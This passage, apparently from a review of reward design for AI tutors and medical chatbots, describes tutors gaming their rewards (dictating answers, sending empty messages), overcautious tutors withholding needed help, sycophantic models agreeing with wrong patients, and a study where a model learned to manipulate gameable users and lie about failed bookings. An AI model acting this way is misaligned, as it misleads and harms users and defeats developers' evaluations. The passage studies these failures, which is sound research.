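Dividing by 1 − p_pre gives the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. A rise from 0.20 to 0.40 and a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 both give a gain of 0.25, because each removes a quarter of the student's errors. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 gives −0.10. The method reduces positive gains when the tutor's messages or private reasoning run too long.

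The researchers replace λ with two pass-or-fail checks, which they call gates. One fails the dialogue if the tutor makes a mathematical error, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. The other fails it if the tutor hands over the solution. A dialogue that fails either gate gets a reward of −0.2, whatever the student's gain. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had similarly given rejected dialogues a fixed negative score in one version of their reward, but their test still favoured telling students the answer.

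The handover gate bars the tutor from naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, even in a question. Asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x. The tutor may name a method once the student has made an attempt. It may demonstrate the idea on a different example at any time.

### Removing one part at a time

Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem should make giving away the answer useless, so Macina and colleagues tested whether the gates were still needed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor four times, once with the full method and three times with one part missing, and gave all four tutors the same masked test on 494 new problems. The last column comes from a different test, in which a scoring model compared the tutor's next message with a human teacher's at the same point in 500 recorded dialogues.

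| Training | Gain on the masked test | Dialogues that handed over the solution (%) | Preferred to the human teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31 | 78 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61 | 65 |
| Without a new problem in the test | 0.23 | 47 | 56 |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13 | 65 |

The tutor trained without gates gave away the solution in 61 per cent of dialogues, about twice as often as the tutor trained with them. The simulated student's gain was practically the same with both tutors, and the 95 per cent intervals overlap almost completely (0.20 to 0.27 and 0.21 to 0.29). The intervals for how often each tutor gave away the solution are far apart. A developer who looked only at the simulated gain would have no reason to prefer either tutor.

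Macina and colleagues mark the 13 per cent in the last row, apparently the best result, as unreliable. In 27 per cent of its turns, that tutor used up its allowance on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message, which can't leak the answer.

The researchers ran each version once, at one model size, and tested one saved copy of each. They conclude that the experiment identifies which behaviour each part affects, but does not establish that each part is necessary. The benefits also varied between tests. On a second collection of recorded dialogues, the scoring model rated the tutor trained without gates above the human teacher 74 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the full version.

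### Why leakage persists when it brings no benefit

Reinforcement learning changes a behaviour only if that behaviour is rewarded more or less than the alternatives. EDUARDO uses a more stable relative of GRPO that also compares dialogues within a group, with 16 dialogues per problem. If telling and guiding both produce a gain of about 0.24, telling dialogues are as likely to score above the group average as below it. The updates then encourage telling on some problems and discourage it on others, with no overall direction, so a model that tends to tell before training can continue to do so. With the gates, telling is rewarded −0.2 and guiding about 0.24, so the updates consistently discourage telling.

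Telling brings the same gain even when the tutor's words are hidden, because the test still includes the student's replies, which can repeat the solution. Macina and colleagues found that the simulated student gained about the same whether it worked out the solution or copied it. Suppose the tutor says that 3(x − 4) = 18 becomes 3x − 12 = 18, and the student replies, "So 3x − 12 = 18, then 3x = 30 and x = 10." The student's reply contains the whole method. While developing their training method, the researchers saw tutors exploit this by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, so they added a rule to the correctness gate against dictating what the student should say.

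Two tutors that gave away the solution in 83 and 93 per cent of dialogues still produced student gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain came from the student's own attempts. They consider the simulated gain a weak way to rank tutors, and base their claims about teaching quality on separate benchmarks.

The gates reduce how often tutors give away the solution, but they don't prevent it. The full 4-billion-parameter tutor still gave it away in 31 per cent of dialogues. The largest EDUARDO tutor, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 9 per cent, the same rate as before training, although training raised the student's gain on the masked test from 0.22 to 0.29. The clearest reduction was in a 14-billion-parameter model, from 98 to 32 per cent.

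### Why the tutor stopped handing over the work

Good teachers withdraw their support as a student improves. They might work through one equation with brackets with the student, give hints on the next, and then ask the student to do three alone. In EDUARDO, each episode covers one problem and ends with the test, so the tutor's reward never reflects what happens over several problems.

Macina and colleagues compared the 27-billion-parameter tutor's moves before and after training. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent of moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 per cent. Moves that supplied answers fell from 15.5 to 2.2 per cent, and those that asked the student to work independently fell to zero.

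Without the gates, telling persisted because it earned as much reward as guiding. Independent work disappeared because it earned less reward within the episode. A tutor has a limited number of turns, and when it uses one to let the student work alone, it doesn't prompt the student to write down something useful for the test. Independent work may also have disappeared because students working alone make mistakes, and the correctness gate fails a dialogue that ends with a mistake uncorrected. The masked test measures whether the student can do without the tutor's words a moment later, but training removed one of the main ways teachers prepare students to do without a tutor.

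The reward also gave no credit for encouraging students, and affirmations stayed at about 2 per cent of moves, roughly the same as before training. Macina and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also note that they used only one simulated student, which lacks human-like working memory and emotions, and that they studied only near transfer within mathematics.

### What counts as a leak

The two experiments give very different leakage rates for the same model. Before any tutor training, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked in 29.3 per cent of dialogues, while Macina and colleagues found 93 per cent. Macina and colleagues also retested the tutor trained in the earlier study and found leakage in 83 per cent of dialogues. The two studies used different tutor instructions, graders and definitions of leakage. The earlier grader mainly counted full answers and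 solved steps that came too early, while the later one also counted naming the method before the student had tried anything. Leakage rates are therefore useful for comparing tutors only under the same definition, grader and prompt.

*Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), which describes a GRPO-trained tutor for elementary science, defines a leak even more broadly. It counts a leak when the tutor uses a core scientific term before the child does. By that standard, every model tested on 10,512 real student questions leaked in more than 96 per cent of its opening replies. But a child can't work out a word like "photosynthesis" from guiding questions, so a reward that penalizes the tutor for introducing such words could discourage it from giving information the child needs.

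How often a tutor gives away the answer also depends on how the student behaves. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), three tutors leaked the answer in 4 to 14 per cent of dialogues with a cooperative simulated student, but in 34 to 82 per cent with one trained to press for it.

### Tutors that withhold too much

Both rewards can also favour a tutor that gives too little help. Suppose that hints don't help a particular student. With λ at 1.5, telling this student the solution earns 0.95 − 1.5, or −0.55, while asking a series of questions that leaves the student with no correct answers earns 0. EDUARDO's reward ranks the two in the same order, giving −0.2 for handing over the solution and 0 for a dialogue that brings no gain.

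The student's results provide some protection because, among dialogues that satisfy the graders, the reward is higher for those that help the student. But training can reinforce such a dialogue only if the tutor produces one. If every acceptable dialogue in the group leaves the student equally stuck, the update can only teach the tutor not to give away the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained one tutor without this protection, leaving the solve rate out of its reward so that essentially only the graders' verdicts counted. It gave away the answer in 3.4 per cent of dialogues, but the solve rate rose by 7.6 points, less than the 11.3 points with the untrained model. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model built for teaching, leaked the answer in 0.9 per cent of dialogues and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points. The researchers suggest that it may penalize leaking too heavily to help students who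 need more direct guidance. Neither result proves that the tutors withheld useful help, because the same test also gives credit for copied answers, which a tutor that never leaks cannot earn.

A tutor can also appear to guide a student without doing so. *RL-Powered Hint Generation for Adaptive Math Tutoring* (Ravindren, 2026), a Stanford class project, used DPO to train a very small model on pairs of hints ranked by a reward. The model learned to suggest thinking step by step about which operation to use, whatever the problem was, and a grader often accepted this. The project is small and unreviewed, so it only illustrates the failure. Macina and colleagues noticed something similar during development, when tutors filled turns with empty messages and were rewarded for gains the student made unaided.

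The best evidence about real students comes from a tutor not trained by reinforcement learning. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 sessions in which university students planned solutions to chemistry problems. The tutor was GPT-4o, instructed in a detailed prompt never to solve the problem and to give increasingly specific hints after mistakes. They counted a student as stuck when their message contained an error, expressed doubt or asked for help, and as recovered when their next message was completely correct.

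Students recovered after 39.7 per cent of first stuck messages, but after only 18.8 per cent once they had been stuck for six messages or more. When the tutor asked one of its scripted questions at the first stuck message, predicted recovery was 20 percentage points higher than when it didn't. By the fourth stuck message, the difference was 3 points. Over the same period, the corresponding difference for addressing the student's error directly rose from 5 to 12 points. If a scripted question had just failed, students recovered 28.1 per cent of the time when the tutor asked another and 39.8 per cent when it addressed the error.

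These are associations, because nobody randomized the tutor's replies. Students still stuck at the fourth message probably had harder problems or weaker knowledge than those who had already recovered. Recovery also means only that the student got the next message right, which doesn't show lasting learning. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to reward questions equally at every point in a dialogue. Giving the answer outright wasn't the remedy either, since it was associated with slightly lower recovery at every stage.

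In about a fifth of sessions, the student gave up before reaching any calculation. In those sessions, the tutor kept asking which concepts were relevant, and three-quarters of exchanges about concepts led to another one. These chemistry students were repeating a step they couldn't do. Slow progress is not always a bad sign, though. In the Hamilton County experiment, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that students with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately.

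A simple ban on answers makes such loops more likely. Ahtisham and colleagues had GPT-5.6 reply as a tutor to 150 of the stuck messages. With no further instructions, it gave a direct answer in about half its replies. When told to guide the student without giving the answer, it asked a question every time and never offered a hint. One student thought that the average atomic mass of a mixture of two isotopes was greater than the mass of either. The tutor with the ban asked two more questions. The tutor from the real sessions corrected the error by saying that the figure was a weighted average and had to fall between the two masses, but left the calculation to the student by asking how they could use that.

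Developers can also limit how long a tutor withholds the answer. The tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) asks guiding questions for up to six replies, then states the correct equation and explains it. A program checks the student's equation and counts the replies, so the language model doesn't have to decide when to stop. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) also uses control outside the model, but to make the tutor withhold the answer while still helping the student make progress. A reward could limit withholding by making the penalty for telling depend on what the student has already tried. EDUARDO's handover gate partly does this by allowing the tutor to name the method after an attempt.

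To find out whether a tutor withholds too much help, developers need a test that penalizes doing so. Zhang, Ross and colleagues point out in *When Help is Unhelpful* that most tutoring benchmarks either always reward holding back or always reward offering support. Their benchmark, TutorMoments, uses points in real tutoring sessions where experienced teachers judged that the student needed help or was ready for a harder challenge. At each of these points, a language model takes over as tutor, and a grader checks whether it does what the teachers thought appropriate.

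Macina and colleagues ran their largest tutor on 100 of these moments. With a plain prompt, it gave suitable support in 96 per cent of the cases that called for it, compared with 60 per cent before training. It challenged students in only 44 per cent of the cases where they were ready. The high support score is encouraging, but the tutor could still fall into loops like those in the chemistry sessions. Zhang and colleagues count guiding questions as support, so a tutor that only asks questions can score well. Each test also ends after three tutor replies, and in the chemistry sessions scripted questions didn't lose most of their benefit until the fourth stuck message.

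## Rewards for engagement and approval

When a tutor keeps asking a stuck student questions, the student may give it a thumbs-down or close the window. Developers can record both reactions immediately and turn either into a reward. An *engagement reward* goes up when people use a system more, such as by sending more messages or finishing more exercises. An *approval reward* goes up when people judge the system favourably, such as by giving a reply a thumbs-up or preferring it to another. The two can conflict, since a student may approve of a clear explanation and then leave.

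Engagement and approval measure how someone reacts to the system, not what a student can do or whether medical advice is right. Three correct answers in a row is a poor test of whether a student can expand brackets, but it does test that skill, and developers can improve it by adding a delay or a new problem. Counting messages more accurately wouldn't show a developer what the student can do. Similarly, the woman with the tight chest could sincerely give top marks to a reply that blamed heartburn.

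### A simulated tutor that overused encouragement

In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) simulated a tutor for a Python course with 27 concepts. The tutor was a neural network, not a language model, and produced no text. It chose among eight actions, such as giving a hint, setting an exercise or encouraging the student. The student was simulated as a set of numbers for engagement, confusion and mastery of each concept. The network learned which action brought the most immediate reward in each situation.

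The researchers compared four versions of this agent. Each taught 30 sessions of 150 interactions, for a total of 120 sessions and 18,000 interactions. The last column shows the mean of the published gains for struggling, average and advanced learners, on a scale where 1 is full mastery.

| Agent | Reward | Interactions spent on encouragement (%) | Average mastery gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-only | Engagement | 25.8 | 0.012 |
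| Mastery-only | Mastery | 1.9 | 0.018 |
| Mixed | 30% engagement, 50% mastery, 20% suitability of the action | 32.6 | 0.013 |
| Constrained | Same as mixed, with limits on the tutor's actions | 12.2 | 0.017 |

Mastery carried half the weight in the mixed agent's reward. The agent still chose encouragement in 32.6 per cent of interactions, although encouragement taught the simulated student nothing.

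The scaling of the reward helps to explain this. Olukola and Rahimi multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100 before applying the weights of 0.3 and 0.5. One encouragement could raise engagement by 0.8, which added 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward. An action that raised mastery by 0.01, roughly the size of step they describe, added 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50, plus any engagement it produced. By the published averages, mastery supplied only about 17 of the 78 points the mixed agent earned per session. A reward that gives learning half the weight may therefore still come mostly from something else.

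The mixed agent encouraged students more often than the engagement-only agent did, which is harder to explain. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement was a reliable source of reward when learning gains were small or uncertain. But an agent rewarded only for engagement has at least as much reason to encourage students. Results varied widely between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

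### Four constraints and a severity index

Olukola and Rahimi argue that adjusting the reward may not be enough, and propose four constraints on what the tutor does.

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Structural safety | The tutor teaches a concept only after the student has mastered its prerequisites |
| Progress safety | Average mastery of the available concepts rises by at least 0.0023 over ten interactions |
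| Behavioural safety | The average mental effort that the tutor's actions demand over ten interactions is at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 (encouragement) to 1 (a challenge) |
| Alignment safety | Total engagement reward is at most 1.2 times total mastery reward, after rescaling both |

The constrained agent's software enforced the structural and behavioural limits during each session. The researchers checked the other two afterwards from the session logs.

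They then combined reward and violations in a Reward Hacking Severity Index:

severity = (agent's total reward / highest total reward of any agent) × V

V = √((v₂² + v₃² + v₄²) / 3)

Here v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the shares of time that the agent broke the progress, behavioural and alignment limits. The index leaves out structural violations, which the researchers set to zero for every agent. Because the formula multiplies reward by violations, an agent scores high only if it earns a lot of reward while breaking the limits.

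The engagement-only agent earned the highest reward, 148.84, so its ratio is 1.000. It broke the three limits 53.8, 70.8 and 67.7 per cent of the time, which gives a V of 0.645 and a severity of 1.000 × 0.645 = 0.645. The constrained agent earned 64.42, a ratio of 0.433. It broke the limits 21.4, 5.8 and 34.5 per cent of the time, which gives a V of 0.237 and a severity of 0.433 × 0.237 = 0.103. (Without rounding the intermediate steps, the formula gives the published figure of 0.102.) The mixed agent had a severity of 0.317 and the mastery-only agent 0.105.

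### Testing the result

Olukola and Rahimi designed the simulator so that encouragement increased engagement more than any other action but had no effect on learning. An agent that maximizes engagement would therefore be expected to overuse it. They call this a worst case and note that well-timed encouragement may help real students persist. The simulation shows that a mixed reward can fail to remove such an incentive, but they tried only one set of weights.

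The index also favours the constrained agent, because one of the three violations it counts is the behavioural limit that this agent's software enforced. Without that term, and with the other two weighted equally, the scores become 0.61 for engagement-only, 0.32 for mixed, 0.12 for constrained and 0.09 for mastery-only. The constrained agent still does much better than the mixed one, so the enforced limit doesn't account for the whole improvement. But the mastery-only agent, which had no constraints, now has the lowest score. Olukola and Rahimi also recalculated the index with 20 combinations of window length and minimum effort, and the mastery-only agent came out ahead in nine.

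The reward ratio also seems to compare different units. The mastery-only agent's total reward was 47.52, almost exactly 100 times its total mastery gain across the 27 concepts, so its ratio divides mastery points by the engagement-only agent's engagement points. If the researchers had multiplied mastery by 200 instead of 100, the mastery-only agent's severity would have doubled to 0.21 even with identical lessons.

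The mastery-only and constrained agents produced similar gains in simulated learning, both higher than the mixed agent's. The difference between the constrained and mixed agents was not statistically significant for any type of learner, so the main evidence for the constraints is which actions the tutor chose.

### The claim about real students

In a companion paper, *MC-CPO* (2026), Olukola and Rahimi claim to have found the same problem in real data from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese maths platform. They analysed 340,988 of the dataset's 16.2 million interactions and report that 90,485 (26.5 per cent) showed the reward-hacking pattern. They counted an interaction as showing the pattern if the student answered correctly but the platform did not raise its assessment of the student's mastery.

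In ordinary practice, students routinely answer correctly without a recorded upgrade in level. If a platform raised a student's level after every fifth correct answer, four out of five correct answers would count as reward hacking, however good the teaching was. Reward hacking also requires a policy that raises a proxy reward, and the paper identifies no engagement-trained policy that chose these exercises. The 26.5 per cent is a rate of correct answers without a recorded upgrade, and it does not measure how often tutoring software exploits its reward.

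On a second platform, the rate was 3.1 per cent. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the gap to differences between the students, but they also measured mastery differently. They used Junyi's own upgrades but estimated mastery on the other platform from whether students' answers were correct.

MC-CPO, the method that gives the paper its name, trains a tutor to maximize engagement within limits. It blocks any concept whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered and penalizes violations of the other three constraints, with penalties that grow while the tutor exceeds a limit. A small example shows why the limits apply during training. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 and teaching earns 0.6, so an agent trained without limits takes the shortcut 99.9 per cent of the time. If developers block the shortcut only after training, the agent earns almost nothing because it never learned to teach. An agent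 trained with MC-CPO learns to teach and earns 0.6.

The evidence beyond this example is weaker. In what they call real-world validation, the researchers trained agents in simulations built from the two platforms' data. No real student used the resulting tutors. MC-CPO increased simulated mastery gains by 18.3 and 54.0 per cent, but it met all three limits in only 20 per cent of runs on the second platform and in none on Junyi. The second platform's baseline results also match those of an earlier, purely simulated experiment on all five published measures, although the two simulations had different numbers of concepts. This raises doubts about how much the student data affected the test.

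### How ratings reward agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how human ratings can increase it. If raters tend to prefer replies that share the user's belief, the reward model learns to score those replies higher, and training makes them more common. In the idealized case, the probability of a reply y after training is

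π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × e^(β r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization. A weaker KL penalty means a larger β.

Suppose a patient with a cold insists that antibiotics will cure it, and the model agrees in 20 per cent of its replies before training. Suppose agreeing replies also score one point higher than correcting ones, which means that raters prefer them about 73 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Training then raises the rate of agreement to 40 per cent with β at 1, and to 65 per cent with β at 2. Even if raters prefer agreement only 55 per cent of the time, stronger optimization, with β at 5, still raises the rate to about 40 per cent. A bias that is easy to miss in the ratings can therefore have a large effect on the trained model.

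Training on ratings doesn't always make a model agree more with a false belief. If replies that correct the belief score higher on average, light training reduces agreement, though strong training can still increase it when a few agreeing replies get exceptionally high scores. A model that never agrees with the belief before training has no agreeing replies to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues found that the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting replies predicted whether agreement would rise or fall in their experiments. This is evidence about the reward itself, whereas they describe most earlier evidence as observational.

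User ratings carry an extra risk because the person who holds the false belief also scores the reply. A trained annotator might know that antibiotics don't cure colds, but the patient in this example doesn't. The Turkish experiment showed that students have similar difficulty judging a tutor. They may also give high ratings to one that hands over the answer.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

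In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

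OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, and a model that has learned to please users should do well on both.

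OpenAI's explanation, which links the behaviour to the thumbs-up reward, is more credible than an outsider's guess because OpenAI could inspect its own training process. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the same update with and without that reward, so we can't tell from its account how much the reward contributed.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

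An earlier experiment did isolate the effect of user feedback, although the users were simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest replies and trained it on them. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only individual replies labelled good or bad, not pairs of replies to compare.

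In one set of therapy-like conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave positive feedback when the chatbot supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win positive feedback from them. Even when 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions included hints about who was gullible, but the model also learned to target gameable users without these hints.

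This result traces the behaviour to the reward, because the model almost always behaved well in these conversations before training, and afterwards it still behaved well with users whose feedback favoured good advice.

Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the problem. When 2 per cent of users could be manipulated into giving positive feedback, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better, but it also backfired. In a ticket-booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead.

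The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how often real patients would do so. It also dates from 2024 and used models that developers have long since replaced. It is still useful because it shows that training on ratings can harm a small group of users while the average results look normal.

### Sycophancy in medical conversations

Medical studies show that sycophancy is common, but most don't investigate its cause. When Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged models' answers to maths and medical questions, the models gave up a correct answer in 14.66 per cent of cases, according to *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency patients who press for unnecessary scans, antibiotics or opioids. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that models complied with illogical medical requests from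 Chen and colleagues (2025) up to 100 per cent of the time.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 diagnostic cases. Each model read a description of the patient's symptoms and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted over three turns on a different diagnosis, without adding any clinical information. The models switched to the patient's incorrect diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations. The rate rose to 32.1 per cent when that diagnosis was close to the correct one, and to 43.0 per cent when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed.

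The patient sometimes named a disease that the researchers had invented. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, adopted the invented disease in 50.0 per cent of these conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. But when the patient's belief was a plausible alternative, the two newer models adopted it more often, GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 per cent of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7 per cent.

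Some of these changes may not be sycophancy in the narrow sense of agreeing with the patient. In another 19.5 per cent of conversations, the models moved to a third diagnosis that the patient hadn't suggested. The models changed their leading diagnosis more often for a patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease than for most patients who argued for one. They may therefore also have been abandoning low-confidence answers when challenged.

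Medical training seems to reduce sycophancy. MedGemma-27B, which shares a base model with Gemma-3-27B, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3 per cent of conversations about a close alternative, compared with 79.2 per cent for Gemma. This comparison shows the combined effect of the medical training but doesn't identify a reward that caused Gemma's sycophancy.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, found similar problems in 600 five-turn dialogues with 20 models. Their simulated patients demanded medication, asked about managing their own health or resisted seeking care. Models often moved towards unsafe agreement as the pressure continued. Instructing the models not to be sycophantic made several of them more robust but didn't eliminate the problem. Like Manoranjan and colleagues, Joy and Farhan tested finished models, so their results can't show whether approval rewards were responsible.

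### Where sycophancy enters training

Researchers can look for the cause of sycophancy by comparing copies of a model that its developers published after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models published this way on three sycophancy benchmarks. At the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

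One benchmark measured how often a model dropped a correct answer to a maths or medical question when challenged. Preference training lowered this rate for two of the three models and raised it from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent for the third, OLMo 3. On another benchmark, which measured how often a model echoed a user's opinions, OLMo 3's score rose more, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent. This increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Removing approval from the reward may therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

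Other evidence suggests that preference training plays a larger role in sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model emerged when developers trained it with DPO. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the preferred replies, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. The increase depended on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, which came from different models. This finding links sycophancy to a method of training on preferences, but not to users' approval.

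The way researchers measure sycophancy may explain part of the disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which examines 13 checkpoints, argues that the rate at which models change their answers reflects both how far the user's claim shifts the model's belief and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. A model that gives the correct diagnosis a 55 per cent probability may switch after a slight push that would not change the answer of a model at 95 per cent. The paper finds that post-training changes firmness far more than it changes the effect of the user's claim. MedGemma's advantage over Gemma could likewise come from holding its diagnoses more firmly.

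None of these medical studies directly tested how rewarding a model for patients' ratings affects its health advice. To do that, researchers would train two copies of the same model, add patients' ratings to the reward for only one, and compare how the two respond to patients who are wrong.

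## Training on simulated students and patients

Collecting enough patients' ratings for that experiment would take a long time, and a model in training could harm patients with replies that nobody has checked. Developers therefore often train on a simulated user, which answers in seconds and can't be harmed. Simulation also suits GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same conversation. EDUARDO's tutor discussed each problem in 16 separate dialogues with the same frozen student model. A real student would remember the earlier dialogues, so later attempts wouldn't start from the same point.

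The risk is *simulator exploitation*, a form of reward hacking in which the policy learns behaviour that works on simulated users but fails on people. For example, a tutor might learn to end every explanation with "So now you can see why the 3 multiplies both terms." A simulated student could repeat the sentence and use it to solve the next equation, while a real student might just say yes.

GRPO uses only the relative scores within a group, so a simulator doesn't have to predict people's scores exactly. Training goes wrong when a simulated student ranks a tutor's hints in a different order from real students. Adak and colleagues found simulated students in 14 of the 88 tutoring studies they classified, and they warn that a simulator can sound realistic and still react unrealistically to teaching.

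### Acted confusion and genuine errors

Developers can simulate a student by prompting a capable model to act confused. The prompt might describe a 13-year-old who forgets to multiply the second term in the brackets. But the model can already solve 3(x − 4) = 18, so it may stop making this mistake and write the right answer after only a vague hint. The tutor then gets a reward even though its hint taught nothing.

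A weaker model, such as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' simulated student, makes errors of its own, so an explanation can help it. But its errors may differ from a child's. For example, it might make mistakes in long multiplication but never make the bracket error.

Neither kind of model has several traits that affect whether teaching or medical advice works.

| Human trait | Capable model told to act the part | Weaker model |
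|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Can claim to have forgotten, but the earlier messages are still in its input | Keeps the whole lesson in its input |
| Boredom | Can write bored replies or leave when its instructions say so | Keeps answering for as long as the tutor writes |
| Fear | Can write frightened sentences without finding the advice any harder to follow | Has no stake in the diagnosis |
| Concealment | Hides only what its script tells it to hide | Has no private history to hide |
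| Poor recall | Reads its symptoms from a script | Has no past events to misremember |

### A simulator trained on chess players

Developers can also train the simulator on records of real learners. For *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter model and trained it on 100,000 records from 100 chess players on the website Lichess. They then trained a separate copy for each of 30 other players on 1,000 of that player's records. They built similar simulators for 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students.

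They tested two abilities. *Behavioural fidelity* is how well the simulator reproduces what the student did without help, which in chess means choosing the same move. *Guidance responsiveness* is how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after reading a tutor's guidance on a mistake. The table gives the chess results. Maia2 is an earlier model that predicts human moves but can't read guidance.

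| Simulator | Same move as the player (%) | Correct move after guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia2 | 45 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4, told to play the student | 23 | 72 |
| StudentSim | 52 | 91 |

GPT-5.4 matched each player's move less than a quarter of the time, even with that player's recent history in its prompt. This is good evidence that describing a learner to a capable model doesn't make it play like that learner.

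The evidence from mathematics is weaker. StudentSim picked the student's own answer from four options 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. But 70.6 per cent of the students' answers were correct, so a program that always chose the correct answer would have beaten both without representing any student's mistakes.

Guidance responsiveness has a larger problem, because it measures whether the simulator reaches the right answer, not whether it reacts as the student would. Lichess records a player's move but no lesson afterwards, so Yang and colleagues had a language model write the guidance and took the corrected move from a chess engine. A simulator that accepted every hint would score 100 per cent, although some hints would still puzzle many real players. StudentSim's score of 91 per cent shows that it is easy to teach, but doesn't show that it responds to hints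 as real players do.

### Using StudentSim to train a chess tutor

Yang and colleagues then used the simulator trained on all 100 players, rather than one of the individual copies, to train a tutor with GRPO. Each episode began with a position and a real player's mistaken move. The tutor wrote an explanation, the simulator chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better the engine rated that move than the original.

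They compared this tutor with one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student and with the starting model, which had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive chess players gave 74 ratings of the guidance without knowing which tutor wrote it.

| Tutor | Free of misleading errors (%) | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 2.99 | 2.80 |
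| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6 | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5 | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained on GPT-5.4 made more misleading errors than the one with no reinforcement learning. Simulator exploitation could cause this, because a false explanation earns full reward if the simulated student then finds a good move. But the difference is small. If each percentage comes from 74 ratings, the two scores correspond to 53 and 56 acceptable responses.

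The StudentSim tutor's large advantage has another possible explanation. Its reward also included two small scoring models that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked, one that penalized wrong descriptions of the board and one that checked for the intended teaching style. These correspond closely to two of the qualities the experts rated, accuracy and personalization. On the quality of guidance, which had no scoring model, the StudentSim tutor led by only 0.23 points. Yang and colleagues argue that the scoring models are part of the simulator's value, since they read its internal representations and couldn't be attached to a closed model like GPT-5.4. But a developer could use a separate grader to check the board descriptions and teaching style, and the study doesn't show how a GPT-5.4 simulator with such a grader would have done.

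The style check may also have mattered because a reward based only on the student's next move favours telling over asking. In the tests of individual simulators, StudentSim found the right move 99.6 per cent of the time after a direct correction and 76.5 per cent after guiding questions. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 96.5 and 51.7 per cent, so the reward favours telling more strongly when GPT-5.4 plays the student. The same incentive made the maths tutors give away answers. It may also help explain why experts gave the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 the lowest score when they rated personalization for a student who prefers questions.

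The experts preferred the tutors' guidance when they read it, but the tutors didn't teach anyone, so the study doesn't show whether players would improve.

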